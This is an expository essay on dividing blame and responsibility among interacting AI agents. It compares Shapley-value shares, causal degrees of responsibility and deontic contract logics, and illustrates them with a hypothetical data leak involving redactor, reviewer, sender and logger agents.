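$$gb(A) = \max_{E_2}\ \max\big(0,\ \Pr\nolimits_{E_1}(\varphi) - \Pr\nolimits_{E_2}(\varphi)\big) \times \frac{N - \max\big(c(A,E_2) - c(A,E_1),\ 0\big)}{N}$$

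where $c$ is the expected cost to the group and $N$ sets how far cost counts as an excuse. Suppose the leak in "two copies" was certain, and an exchange of messages between the two agents would have cut its probability to 0.1 at an extra cost of 20, with $N = 100$. If they had no better option, their group blameworthiness is $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$. If the agents had no channel between them, coordination would have been very costly or impossible and the figure would be close to 0, as it would be for fishermen with no common language.

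Friedenberg and Halpern divide this amount by the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that gives each member its average marginal contribution to coalitions. With $n$ agents, agent $j$'s share is

$$\sum_{A \ni j} \frac{(|A|-1)!\,(n-|A|)!}{n!}\,\big[gb(A) - gb(A \setminus \{j\})\big]$$

The sum covers every group that contains $j$, and the bracket is what $j$ adds to that group's blameworthiness. If the agents enter a room one at a time in random order, the fraction is the probability that the agents already in the room are exactly the other members of $A$ when $j$ enters. In the example, neither agent could have prevented the leak alone, so the first to enter adds 0 and the second adds 0.72. Each enters second half the time, so each gets a share of 0.36.

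The case for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule with three properties, as H. P. Young proved in 1985. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the whole group's blameworthiness. Symmetry requires that renaming the agents doesn't change any agent's share. Strong monotonicity requires that if an agent adds at least as much to every group's blameworthiness in one situation as in another, its share is at least as large in the first.

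Friedenberg and Halpern give the example of a committee of seven that rejects a good bill because five members vote no. One of the five believed that each colleague had a 60 percent chance of voting yes. She also believed that any $n$ members could raise everyone's chances by $5n$ percentage points through social pressure, at a cost of $100n$, and that changing her own vote would cost her a further 2,000. Given these beliefs, the committee's blameworthiness is about 0.39 and her share is about 0.07. If changing her vote had cost only 500, her share would rise to 0.12. A member who held the original beliefs but voted yes would still have a share of about 0.02, because she could have pressured the others.

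Efficiency holds only within one set of beliefs and costs. If the auditor judges each agent by its own beliefs, as Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame usually does, the shares need not add up to any particular total. To split a bill, the auditor would have to judge all the agents by the same beliefs and costs, such as the beliefs a reasonable agent would have held.

Some philosophers would reject efficiency altogether. Friedenberg and Halpern cite D. E. Cooper, who compared collective responsibility to the flavour of a stew, which comes from how the ingredients combine, not from a measurable amount in each. Reid and colleagues take a similar view of diffuse causation, attributing such failures only to the participating agents as a group.

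### Two vehicles on an icy road

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, by Mu and Najib, applies the Shapley value to agents whose actions may fail. In one example, two autonomous vehicles approach a junction in snow. Each can brake, and they crash unless at least one stops. Braking fails to stop the first vehicle with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. In the case to be judged, neither brakes.

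Here a coalition consists of the vehicles that keep to what they did. Its value $v$ is the probability of a crash if every vehicle outside it does its best to avoid one:

- $v(\{1,2\}) = 1$, because neither vehicle brakes.
- $v(\{1\}) = 0.6$, because the second vehicle now brakes but may fail to stop.
- $v(\{2\}) = 0.2$, because the first vehicle now brakes but may fail to stop.
- $v(\varnothing) = 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.12$, because both vehicles brake and they crash only if both fail.

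With two agents, the Shapley value is the average of what a vehicle adds when it joins first and what it adds when it joins second:

$$\text{first vehicle: } \tfrac12(0.6 - 0.12) + \tfrac12(1 - 0.2) = 0.64$$

$$\text{second vehicle: } \tfrac12(0.2 - 0.12) + \tfrac12(1 - 0.6) = 0.24$$

The shares add up to 0.88. The remaining 0.12 is the probability of a crash even if both had braked, and Mu and Najib attribute it to neither vehicle. By the same reasoning, if both had braked and crashed anyway, each would have a share of 0.

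The first vehicle bears more of the blame because it had more power to prevent the crash. Braking alone, it would have prevented the crash with probability 0.8, compared with 0.4 for the second vehicle. If both had braked, the probability would have been 0.88. An auditor can also calculate the Shapley value directly from these probabilities, and the result is again 0.64 for the first vehicle and 0.24 for the second.

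The calculation lets a maker lower its agent's share of blame by making the agent less capable, although it seems right to expect more of an agent that could have done more. If the first vehicle's maker had fitted brakes as poor as the second's, the unavoidable probability would be $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$, and each vehicle's share would be 0.32. The first vehicle's share would halve although it behaved in exactly the same way, and the second's would rise from 0.24. A vendor could similarly lower its reviewer's share of a leak by supplying a reviewer that misses more files. To object to that, the auditor needs a standard for how good the brakes or the reviewer should have been, which the calculation does not contain.

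### What to ask of a blame rule

Triantafyllou and colleagues compare several ways of dividing blame, including the Shapley value. Their agents act repeatedly, each following a policy (a rule for choosing actions). The blame to be divided is the gap between the performance the agents could have achieved together and their expected performance under their actual policies. The researchers also calculate how much of that gap each group of agents could have closed by changing its policies while the others kept theirs.

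They consider five rules. *Marginal contribution* blames each agent for what it could have gained by itself. The *Shapley value* averages what an agent adds to groups over all orders of joining, while the *Banzhaf index* averages it over all groups of the other agents, weighted equally. *Max-efficient rationality* assigns as much blame as possible without blaming any group for more than that group could have gained. The last rule, *average participation*, is their own. The table shows which rules meet each requirement in full.

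| Property | Requirement | Rules that satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Total blame does not exceed the gap | Max-efficient rationality, Shapley, average participation |
| Efficiency | Total blame equals the gap | Shapley |
| Rationality | No group gets more blame than it could have gained | Max-efficient rationality |
| Symmetry | Agents that contribute equally get equal blame | All except max-efficient rationality |
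| Invariance | An agent that adds nothing to any group gets no blame | All five |
| Contribution monotonicity | Blame depends only on what an agent adds to each group, and does not fall as that rises | Marginal contribution, Shapley, Banzhaf |
| Performance monotonicity | An agent that improves performance, with the others unchanged, does not get more blame | Marginal contribution |

Performance monotonicity is their main addition. Without it, a rule can discourage an agent from improving. A small game shows how the Shapley value fails this requirement. Two agents each choose 0, 1 or 2. They earn nothing if both choose 0, and 2 if both choose 2 or if one chooses 2 and the other 0. Otherwise they earn 0.9.

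Suppose both agents choose 0. Either could have closed the whole gap of 2 by choosing 2 instead, so each gets blame of 1. If the first agent switches to 1, earnings rise from 0 to 0.9 and the gap narrows to 1.1. The second agent can then no longer change the result, so its blame falls to 0. The first could still have closed the gap by choosing 2, so its blame rises to the full 1.1, even though its switch improved the result.

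Triantafyllou and colleagues use this game to prove that no rule can combine efficiency, symmetry, invariance and performance monotonicity. An auditor who insists that shares add up to a fixed total will therefore have to accept some cases like this one, sometimes treat equal agents unequally, or sometimes blame agents that contributed nothing.

The Banzhaf index has a different fault. The blame it assigns can add up to more than the gap. It agrees with the Shapley value for two agents, but not in general for more. Suppose three agents each release a different fragment of a customer's data, and any two fragments identify the customer. To prevent the identification, two agents must hold back. For each agent, there are four possible groups of the others, and adding the agent turns failure into success only for the two groups with exactly one member. The Banzhaf index therefore gives each agent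 2/4, and the three shares add up to 1.5 times the blame there is to divide. The Shapley value gives each agent 1/3.

Average participation splits what each group of agents could have gained equally among the group's pivotal members, meaning those who add something to at least one group. An agent's blame is its total from these splits divided by the number of non-empty groups. In the game above, the first agent's blame falls from 1 to about 0.73 when it improves, as it should. However, the gap is then 1.1 and the second agent gets no blame, so about a third of the gap is unassigned. The rule is therefore not efficient, and it guarantees performance monotonicity only if the improvement leaves the same agents pivotal.

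Simulations by Triantafyllou and colleagues confirm these differences. In one, two agents steer an actor across a grid where some cells carry penalties. The first agent picks moves, and the second can override them at a penalty, using a model of how the first behaves. The second agent performs best when its model is correct, so a blame rule that rewards performance should assign it the least blame then. Marginal contribution and average participation met this condition, but the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index did not.

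In the other simulation, four agents move through a graph, and the researchers vary how many of them must change course to improve the result. When one agent was enough, marginal contribution assigned more blame than there was to divide. When at least two had to change, marginal contribution assigned none, and the Banzhaf index assigned too much. Average participation never assigned too much, but it assigned less in total as the need for coordination grew. The Shapley value always assigned exactly the full amount.

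These tests used small artificial environments. Four agents form only 16 groups, but each additional agent doubles that number, so 30 agents would form more than a billion. Triantafyllou and colleagues conclude that no single rule is best and no ranking of the properties suits every problem.

### Uncertainty about the agents' policies

Applying any of these rules requires knowing how each agent would behave, and an auditor usually has only an estimate. Blackstone consistency requires that this uncertainty never raise an agent's blame above what it would be with full knowledge. Triantafyllou and colleagues named this requirement after the jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

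An auditor can satisfy the requirement by listing every policy that fits the evidence, calculating each agent's blame under each policy, and assigning each agent its own lowest figure. As long as the true policies are on the list, no agent gets more blame than it should.

In the simulations, when the researchers plugged their best estimate of the policies into the Shapley formula, they typically over-blamed an agent, and by more as the uncertainty grew. The cautious version never over-blamed anyone but left more and more blame unassigned. Average participation stayed closest to its full-knowledge figures, while the Shapley value assigned more blame in total. Marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality assigned no blame even at low uncertainty. The cautious Shapley calculation was also slower, taking about 92 seconds on a laptop for the four-agent graph, compared with 2 seconds for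 the ordinary one.

Triantafyllou and colleagues recognise that blaming agents too little can encourage bad behaviour. Auditors of AI agents face a further problem, because the operator may control the evidence. If the operator discloses less, more policies stay on the list, and the lowest blame figure on the list either stays the same or falls. The presumption of innocence protects an agent when the auditor lacks information, so it can also reward an operator for withholding that information.

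### Responsibility over a sequence of decisions

The blame in those simulations is for average performance over many runs, but an auditor of the leak has the trace of only one. In *Who is Responsible?*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) calculate Shapley shares from a single recorded safety violation. They tested the method on three road-accident scenarios in a driving simulator. For each step in the record, they model what would happen if some agents switched to the safest available action while the rest repeated what they did, and all agents then acted as safely as possible from the next step on. This isolates the effect of that one step.

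This works badly for a chain of checks. If the redactor leaves the record unredacted but every later agent acts as safely as possible, the reviewer blocks the file and nothing leaks. If the reviewer lets the file through, the sender can still hold it back. Only the sender's step makes a leak unavoidable, so the sender gets all the responsibility, even though it was the only one of the four agents that followed its instructions.

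Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, look instead for the actual causes of one outcome. These processes are a standard model of several agents acting over a series of steps, each seeing only part of the situation. The paper turns this model into a structural causal model by treating all randomness as part of the context, and adds variables for the information each agent based each decision on.

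Those variables matter because changing one decision may change the conditions for the next. In one example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water. An assassin sees this and poisons the wine, and the victim dies. The 2015 Halpern-Pearl definition counts the bodyguard's act as a cause because, with the poison held fixed in the wine, putting the antidote in the wine would have saved the victim. But the bodyguard had no control over the outcome, because the assassin would have poisoned the water if the antidote had been in the wine.

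Their own definition starts from a smallest set of actions that, if changed, would have altered the outcome. An action in that set is part of the cause if the agent would still have had the same information when it acted. Otherwise, the action is only a contingency. The assassin alone could have saved the victim, so only the assassin's act is a cause.

Triantafyllou and colleagues also change how degrees of responsibility treat an agent's own later actions. Suppose a sender sends the record once and would have tried again if the first attempt had not gone out. Preventing the leak would require changing both the sending and the retry, so Chockler and Halpern's measure, applied to single actions, gives the sender 1/2. Without the retry, it would give 1. An agent's responsibility should not be halved because it would have tried again, so Triantafyllou and colleagues leave the agent's own contingencies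 out of the count, which gives 1 in both cases. Their measure also takes a weighted average over the causes in which an agent took part, instead of using only the one that gives the highest degree. The resulting degrees still need not add up to 1.

To test how much this matters, the researchers played 250 games of a card game in which two teams of two bid for prizes. With six cards per player, a team takes 12 actions per game. In half of those games, the Halpern-Pearl definition put at least two actions in a cause that, by the researchers' criterion, belonged among the contingencies. The largest total change in the agents' degrees of responsibility after correcting such departures was between 50 and 112 percent, depending on the measure. These figures measure departures from criteria the researchers chose themselves. The results still show that two auditors with the same trace can assign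 quite different degrees of responsibility if they define a cause differently. A single drawn game with five cards produced 19 combinations of cause, alternative action and contingency. The researchers also assumed that they knew the policies and the context completely.

The causal and coalition methods are closely connected. In *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025) convert a structural causal model into a game in which each agent's possible actions are the values of its variable. They show that a group's choices are a Halpern-Pearl cause of an outcome if and only if the group had a strategy to prevent it, provided the other agents act as the causal model prescribes. In "two copies", for instance, the two acts together are the cause, and only the two agents together could have prevented the leak.

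### Shares of the leak

To divide blame for the leak, let a coalition's value be 1 if the coalition could have averted the leak while the other agents acted as they did, and 0 if not.

In the main case, the redactor, the reviewer and the sender could each have averted the leak alone. Whichever of them comes first in a random order therefore adds 1, and the other two add nothing. Each comes first a third of the time, so each gets 1/3, and the logger gets 0. In "two fragments", the agent that comes first adds 1, for the same reason. In "two copies", the first adds nothing and the second adds 1, because both have to hold back. Each agent gets 1/2 in both of these cases.

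| Version | Agent | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value | Banzhaf index | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main case | Redactor, reviewer, sender (each) | 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 14/45 |
| | Logger | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Two copies" | Each agent | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| "Two fragments" | Each agent | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The Shapley value thus misses a difference that degrees of responsibility record, which is that any agent could have stopped the leak alone in "two fragments" but none could in "two copies". Any rule that divides a fixed total and treats equal agents equally has the same limitation, because it must give halves in both variants. Average participation can distinguish them only because its total varies. Its figures also depend on bystanders. Without the logger, the three other agents in the main case would have 1/3 each instead of 14/45.

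The wording of the specification also affects the shares. In "two copies", the first agent has a share of 1 if the outcome is that its own copy leaves the company, since it alone controls that. Its share falls to 1/2 if the outcome is widened to any copy leaving. This is a counterexample to Mu and Najib's claim that widening an avoidable outcome to include more cases never lowers an agent's responsibility for it.

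An auditor who wants to split a bill also has to decide whether to count agents or firms. Suppose one firm supplied both the redactor and the reviewer, and another supplied the sender. The sender's vendor owes a third if the auditor counts agents, but half if the auditor counts firms, because either firm could have averted the leak. If the first firm replaced its reviewer with two reviewers in a row, and both let the file through, the sender's share by agent would drop to a quarter, even though the sender did nothing differently.

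## The deontic view: blame for breaking a rule

A good reason to blame agents for breaking rules, rather than for their causal share of a failure, is that an agent, or the party that answers for it, can know beforehand what will count against it and can avoid blame through its own conduct alone. For example, the firm that supplies the sender can read the sender's instructions before it agrees to supply the agent. It cannot know in advance what share of a leak a Shapley calculation would assign to it, because that share depends on how many other agents could have stopped the leak.

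The causal test offers no such security. *AUDITA* describes an insider whose agent issues a harmful command whenever an innocent agent has sent a certain message, and otherwise behaves well. The innocent agent's message is then a but-for cause of the harm, with degree of responsibility 1, and even a perfect record would confirm it. Nobody can make an innocent agent breach a duty in this way. *AUDITA* proves that an agent that kept its duties never counts as culpable, provided each duty concerns only the agent's own messages and omissions and the inputs it acted on.

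Blame for breaches also doesn't depend on how things turn out. Suppose the reviewer lets two unredacted files through, and a network fault keeps one inside the company. The reviewer broke its norm twice in the same way, and an auditor looking for breaches will record both. In a similar example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004), two drivers forget to have their brakes checked and both sets of brakes fail, but only one driver finds a child in the road. If we may judge people only for what is under their control, the two drivers deserve the same judgement. H. L. A. Hart similarly asked why a criminal should be punished less because the harm he intended happened not to occur.

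Ordinary judgements of blame often depend on the outcome. People blame a murderer more than someone whose intended victim tripped just as the bullet arrived, and American law punishes murder more severely than attempted murder. When the aim is repair, though, there is a strong case for ignoring the outcome, because a reviewer that missed a file has the same defect whether or not the file got out.

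Blame for breaking a rule can still depend on luck. The reviewer's norm is to block unredacted files, so a reviewer that passes every file unread breaks it only on days when the redactor also fails. Philosophers call this circumstantial luck, which is luck in the situations an agent faces. If the norm were to inspect every file, the careless reviewer would break it every day.

The third attraction is that an auditor can find a breach by comparing the trace with the rule, without modeling what would have happened otherwise. The program in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) turns each rule into a small automaton and runs a recorded series of tool calls through it. The check doesn't use a language model, so the same trace always gets the same verdict.

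Each of their contracts also separates an assumption about the environment from a guarantee by the agent. In one example, the contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and the agent guarantees to issue refunds only within the authorised limit. If the service fails, the agent is not in breach. The choice of assumptions therefore determines which failures excuse an agent. A reviewer's contract could reasonably assume that files arrive in a readable format. If it assumed that the redactor had already redacted them, it would excuse the reviewer for missing the redactor's failure, and there would be little point in having a reviewer.

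### Obligation, prohibition and permission

Deontic logic became a branch of symbolic logic in its own right with the work of G. H. von Wright in 1951. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) explains, the usual approach takes obligation as basic and defines the other notions from it. If $O\,p$ means that $p$ is obligatory, then

$$F\,p = O\,\neg p \qquad\qquad P\,p = \neg O\,\neg p$$

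so $p$ is forbidden if its opposite is obligatory, and permitted if its opposite is not. Necessity and possibility have the same structure, with one important difference. Whatever is necessary is true, but what is obligatory may fail to happen. Without that gap there would be no breaches to find.

In this simple form, the formulas don't specify an agent. "It ought to be that nobody sends the record" is closer to a system norm than to a rule an auditor could blame one agent for breaking. Later logics add an operator for an agent bringing something about, which distinguishes an agent's duty not to send the record from a wider duty to see to it that nobody sends it. An agent with the wider duty would breach it by doing nothing while another agent sent the record.

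*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) applies these notions to agents built on language models. Joshi and colleagues argue that most current policy software can only allow or deny an action, whereas organisations also need to specify what an agent must do afterwards. In their example, a compliance officer has 60 seconds to log any access to regulated data. The logger's duty in the leak is similar, because it arises only once a file has gone out. They also provide for dispensations, which release an agent from a duty in stated circumstances.

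### Duties that arise from a breach

Some duties apply only to an agent that has already broken another one. The company might require the redactor to redact every record, and to flag the file for the reviewer if it misses any. People follow instructions like these easily, but early deontic logic could not represent them properly.

Roderick Chisholm showed the problem in 1963 with a story about Jones. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours, and it ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them. He doesn't go. The story makes sense, but its most direct translation into standard deontic logic is contradictory. The first two statements imply that Jones ought to tell his neighbours and the last two that he ought not to, but an axiom of the logic rules out conflicting obligations. Other translations avoid the contradiction only by making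 one of the four statements follow from another.

Kharraz and colleagues handle such duties with an operator for reparation, written $C \blacktriangleright C'$. The contract $C'$ comes into force at the moment $C$ fails. The whole contract holds if either $C$ holds or $C'$ does afterwards, and fails only if both fail. The redactor's instructions would be

$$O_{\text{redactor}}(\text{redact}) \blacktriangleright O_{\text{redactor}}(\text{flag})$$

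The duty to flag begins only after the duty to redact has been violated, so the redactor never has to satisfy both at the same step. If it flags the file, it has kept the contract as a whole, but less well than if it had redacted the record.

### A contract logic for two agents

Kharraz and colleagues build their logic for two parties, numbered 0 and 1. Each party has its own trace, which lists the actions it attempted at each step, and an action succeeds only if both parties attempt it at the same step. A party can "attempt" an action by making room for the other. For example, when robot 0 goes to its charging port, robot 1 attempts the same action by staying out of the way. The traces can therefore represent both cooperation and interference.

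| Norm on party $p$ | The norm holds at a step if | Blame if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation, $O_p(a)$ | Both parties attempt $a$ | Party $p$ if it did not attempt $a$, otherwise the other party |
| Prohibition, $F_p(a)$ | At least one party does not attempt $a$ | Party $p$ |
| Permission, $P_p(a)$ | Party $p$ does not attempt $a$, or both parties do | The other party |

In this logic, permission to send files is a right, which means that sending them is not forbidden and that the other party has a duty not to obstruct it. In standard deontic logic, permission means only that sending them is not forbidden. If a company gave its sender an unrestricted right of this kind, the reviewer would breach its duty every time it blocked a file.

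*Contracts for Interacting Two-Party Systems* (2012), which sets out an earlier logic, equates a prohibition with an obligation not to perform the action. Under the rules of Kharraz and colleagues, a prohibition is violated only if the forbidden action succeeds, so an agent that tried to send a forbidden record would not be in breach if the other party didn't cooperate. Luck in the outcome therefore affects the verdict, and an auditor who thinks it shouldn't would need to forbid the attempt.

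### Who gets the blame when a lift fails

Suppose party 0 is obliged to lift a package, $O_0(\text{lift})$, and lifting it takes both parties. The lift can fail in three ways. If only party 1 attempts it, party 0 gets the blame. If only party 0 attempts it, party 1 gets the blame for not helping, even though the obligation is addressed to party 0. If neither attempts it, only party 0 gets the blame.

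To compare these verdicts with degrees of responsibility, let $A = 1$ mean that party 0 does not attempt the lift and $B = 1$ mean that party 1 does not. The lift fails if $A \lor B$, the same equation as for the leak in "two copies".

| Who attempts the lift | Blame under the contract logic | Party 0's degree of responsibility | Party 1's degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only party 1 | Party 0 | 1 | 0 |
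| Only party 0 | Party 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | Party 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The two approaches agree whenever one party tries to lift and the other doesn't, but they disagree when neither tries, because degrees of responsibility don't depend on whose job it was to lift.

Kharraz and colleagues reason that party 0, by not attempting the lift, has already violated the contract and so releases party 1 from any duty to cooperate. But both parties act at the same step, and the argument would be convincing only if party 1 could see that party 0 was not going to lift. If party 1 decides not to help, it is blamed only if party 0 happens to attempt the lift. Its conduct is the same either way, so its blame depends on luck, which blame for breaches was supposed to exclude.

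Whoever writes the contract can avoid this by addressing the duty to both parties, as $O_0(\text{lift}) \land O_1(\text{lift})$. Each party that doesn't attempt the lift is then to blame. If neither attempts it, both are to blame, which Kharraz and colleagues call double blame. In their own example, one party owes two joint actions at the same step, $O_p(a) \land O_p(b)$. Party $p$ doesn't attempt $a$, the other party doesn't help with $b$, and each is to blame for one failure.

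### Second chances and the mistake score

In the robots' full contract, either robot may charge between packages. When a robot detects a package, it has a duty to lift it, and if the lift fails, the robots get one more chance:

$$O_p(\text{lift}) \blacktriangleright O_p(\text{lift})$$

If robot 0 attempts both lifts and robot 1 helps with neither, robot 1 is to blame. If robot 0 instead gives up after the first attempt, so that neither robot lifts at the second chance, robot 0 alone is to blame, because under the rule for reparations, blame depends only on who caused the reparation to fail.

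Causal responsibility is quite different in this second version. The robots would have lifted the package if robot 1 had helped the first time, so robot 1's refusal has degree 1. Robot 0's decision to give up has degree 1/2, since it would have mattered only if robot 1 had been willing to lift at the second chance. Under the contract logic, only robot 0 is to blame, even though it tried once and robot 1 never tried. An auditor could defend this by saying that the contract required robot 0 to keep trying, but few people would think that robot 1 deserved to escape blame.

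The *mistake score* corrects for this. It counts the norms each party failed, including failures the parties later repaired. When robot 0 gives up, each robot has a score of 1, robot 1 for the first failed lift and robot 0 for the second. The score can also distinguish runs that satisfied the contract. In another example, robot 0 fails to lift at the first chance although robot 1 is ready, and both lift at the second. Nobody gets the blame, because the contract holds, but robot 0 has a score of 1.

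Unlike a Shapley share, the mistake score counts each failed norm in full against the party to blame for it. Every failed norm adds one to the score, however serious it was, so a missing time of dispatch would count as much as a missed customer record. Kharraz and colleagues suggest accounting for the costs of actions in future work.

### The blame automaton

A program can apply these rules with what Kharraz and colleagues call a *blame automaton*, which reads both parties' traces one step at a time. For $O_0(\text{lift})$, the automaton moves to a "satisfied" state if both parties attempt the lift. If party 0 doesn't attempt it, the automaton moves to a state that records a violation by party 0. If only party 0 attempts it, the automaton moves to a state that records a violation by party 1. It also has states for a violation by both parties and for a violation by neither. If the contract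 provides for a reparation, a failure moves the automaton to the start of the reparation instead of to a final state.

An auditor can apply the automaton to a recorded run. A developer with models of both agents can use it before the agents run to check whether a given agent could be blamed in any possible run. Kharraz and colleagues prove that the automaton assigns blame exactly as their rules do. Its size grows in proportion to the contract's size in simple cases, but can grow exponentially if the contract's duties depend on complicated patterns of earlier events.

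### Contracts that nobody can keep

A contract can also fail with nobody to blame. Suppose the company adds a second norm that the sender must never send an unredacted record. When the reviewer lets an unredacted file through, the sender has a duty to send it and a duty not to, so it breaks a norm whatever it does.

Standard deontic logic excludes conflicting obligations by axiom, but real instructions do conflict. Kharraz and colleagues allow for this by defining a conflict as a point where two parts of a contract have not yet failed together but every possible next step would make them fail. From that point, neither party gets the blame. To find a conflict, the auditor has to consider steps that nobody took, but this requires only the contract and the trace, not a prediction of how the agents would have behaved.

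It seems right to clear an agent that could not have complied. The fault lies with the person or firm that wrote the norms, but the logic does not include that author as a party. Under the causal test, however, the sender's degree of responsibility for the leak is still 1.

However, the exemption also protects agents that caused the conflict themselves. In one example, party 0 must do $b$, or else do $c$ at the next step, while another part of the contract forbids party 1 to do $c$ at that next step. If party 0 doesn't do $b$, the two requirements for $c$ conflict, because every action takes both parties. Nobody is blamed when the contract then fails, even though party 0 could have prevented the conflict by doing $b$. The exemption depends only on whether the parties can still keep the contract, not on how they became unable to.

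Joshi and colleagues propose resolving conflicts in advance with *meta-policies*, which are rules about which rule takes priority. In their example, a company forbids the export of regulated datasets but permits it for an agent with a credential from a named compliance authority, and a meta-policy gives the permission priority. If the company had ranked the prohibition on the sender above the sender's duty to send, the sender could have complied by withholding the file, and sending it would have been a breach.

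### Limits of the logic

The logic covers only two parties, which act at the same time and both know the contract. None of these assumptions fits the leak very well. The company has four agents, and they act in turn, so the reviewer receives what the redactor has already done. Kharraz and colleagues leave interaction at different times to future work and expect the extension to more parties to be easy. Hvitved, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, in *A trace-based model for multiparty contracts*, already allow for more than two parties. They attribute every breach of a contract to a set of parties, and derive a program that monitors a contract while it is running.

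The assumption that everyone knows the contract is harder to give up. If the company changed the reviewer's norms without updating the reviewer's instructions, the reviewer could break a norm it had never seen. It would still technically have breached the contract, but the argument from advance notice would no longer support blaming it.

Kharraz and colleagues deliberately leave out intention and moral responsibility. *A Stit Logic of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2022) includes both intention and knowledge. ("Stit" stands for "seeing to it that".) If an agent ought to have prevented an outcome and didn't, its blame is lowest if it neither knew nor intended that it was letting the outcome happen. The blame is greater if it knew, and greatest if it also intended it. An agent with no relevant duty gets neither praise nor blame. This account is richer, but it makes an agent's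 duties depend on which of its available actions would have had the best results. The auditor therefore again needs a model of the alternatives, and not needing one is a major advantage of the contract logic.

### Breaches in the leak

Each agent in the leak can perform its duty alone, so an auditor can set aside the rules for joint action and check only whether each agent did what its norm required. In the table, angle brackets contain the event that triggers a duty.

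| Agent | Norm | In breach? | Degree of responsibility for the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redactor | $\langle\text{record arrives}\rangle\ O(\text{redact})$ | Yes | 1 |
| Reviewer | $\langle\text{unredacted file arrives}\rangle\ O(\text{block})$ | Yes | 1 |
| Sender | $\langle\text{unblocked file arrives}\rangle\ O(\text{send})$ | No | 1 |
| Logger | $\langle\text{file goes out}\rangle\ O(\text{record time})$ | Yes | 0 |
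| Each agent in "two copies" | $F(\text{send unredacted record})$ | Yes | 1/2 |

The auditor has to check these norms separately because Kharraz and colleagues look for the earliest cause of a violation. If the company joined all four duties into a single contract, that contract would fail as soon as the redactor did, and the reviewer and the logger would not be blamed for their later breaches. "Cause" here means a cause of the contract's failure, not of the leak. Kharraz and colleagues write that their blame "derives from the norms", while related work depends on a notion of causality.

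In "two copies", the deontic verdict is simpler than the causal one. Each agent broke the prohibition, and neither is excused by the other's copy. With a hundred copies there would be a hundred breaches, each as complete as if the agent had acted alone, whereas each agent's degree of responsibility would fall to 1/100. In "two fragments", no agent commits a breach, so an auditor who relies on agent norms has nobody to blame.

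The sender is not to blame because it did what it was told, which is the verdict most people would want and the right reason for it. But the same defence would hold if the sender could see the customer's name in the file. Giving the sender a preview earlier raised its degree of blame from 0.01 to 1, but here it changes nothing, because the sender's norm is still to send every unblocked file. The company could add a norm against knowingly sending customer records, but it would apply only to future runs. Advance notice therefore protects agents from unexpected blame, including when whoever wrote the rules failed to foresee something.

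The verdicts therefore depend heavily on the rulebook. In one experiment, *AUDITA* kept the causal facts of each case fixed and changed only the standard of duty. The degrees of responsibility stayed the same, but the finding on culpability changed in 69.8 percent of cases. Modellers can also change causal verdicts by choosing different variables. But a company normally writes its norms before an incident, while an auditor usually builds the causal model afterwards, when the parties already know which model would suit them.

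### The logger's breach

The obvious objection to blaming agents for breaches is that it means blaming the logger along with the redactor and the reviewer, even though the logger's breach had nothing to do with the leak. If the customer whose record leaked asked who was to blame, naming the logger would be absurd.

Defenders can reply that the auditor should report the logger's failure to record the time of dispatch as a separate finding, without blaming the logger for the leak. *AUDITA* does this when an agent's breach made no difference, naming the agent for the breach and clearing it of the outcome. *Collaboration Contracts for Cross-Organizational Industrial Agents* (2026), on agents that make commitments between firms, similarly separates an acceptance that nobody authorised from a failure to carry out the business, because the two need different remedies. Separate findings also help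 the company that runs the logger, since the logger needs repair whether or not anything leaked.

The reply is correct, but if a breach is only a finding about the agent and its norm, the same is true of the redactor's breach. The auditor therefore cannot tell from a list of breaches which ones the customer has reason to complain about, and needs another way to connect a breach to the leak.

An auditor can exclude some irrelevant breaches without a causal model by considering what each norm is for. The duties to redact and to block exist to keep customer records inside the company, and the duty to record the time does not. Negligence law similarly requires that the harm fall within the scope of the duty. This test excludes the logger, but not every irrelevant breach. Suppose the reviewer had blocked the file that leaked, the sender had sent it anyway, and the reviewer had let through a different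 unredacted file that never left the company. The reviewer would have broken a norm meant to prevent leaks, but that breach would not have contributed to the leak. To exclude it as well, the auditor has to answer the causal question of whether it made a difference to the leak.

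## When the group fails and no agent has broken a rule

In "two fragments", neither agent broke a rule. One released a customer's postcode, the other released the date of birth, and each had permission to do so. The recipient can now identify the customer by combining the two, so the run fails the specification. The specification defines only what must not leave the company, and doesn't assign either agent the duty to withhold its information.

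Many ordinary rules have the same form. *A Unified Logical Framework for Reasoning about Deontic Properties* (Kulicki, Trypuz and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a rule that no more than four people may be in a lift. The rule forbids a state without specifying who should prevent it. If five people step in together, the rule is violated, and any one of them could have prevented the violation by waiting.

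### System norms and agent norms

Marek Sergot and Robert Craven developed a framework that separates the two kinds of norm. It represents a system as a set of states and the possible transitions between them, and several agents may act in the same transition. *The logic of unwitting collective agency* (Sergot 2008) colours each state and transition green if it complies with the system norms and red if it does not. A green transition from a green state must end in a green state, so any transition from a green state to a red state is itself red.

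Each transition also has a separate colour for each agent, which shows whether that agent's part in it complied with the agent's norms. A transition can therefore be green for every agent and red for the system. Sergot writes that this is common and often desirable.

Sergot lets a designer add a coherence constraint, under which a breach by any agent makes the transition red for the system as well. For the company with the leak, the logger's failure to record a time would then count as a failure of the whole system. Even with this constraint, the system can fail while every agent complies, because the constraint doesn't require a system failure to involve a breach by any agent.

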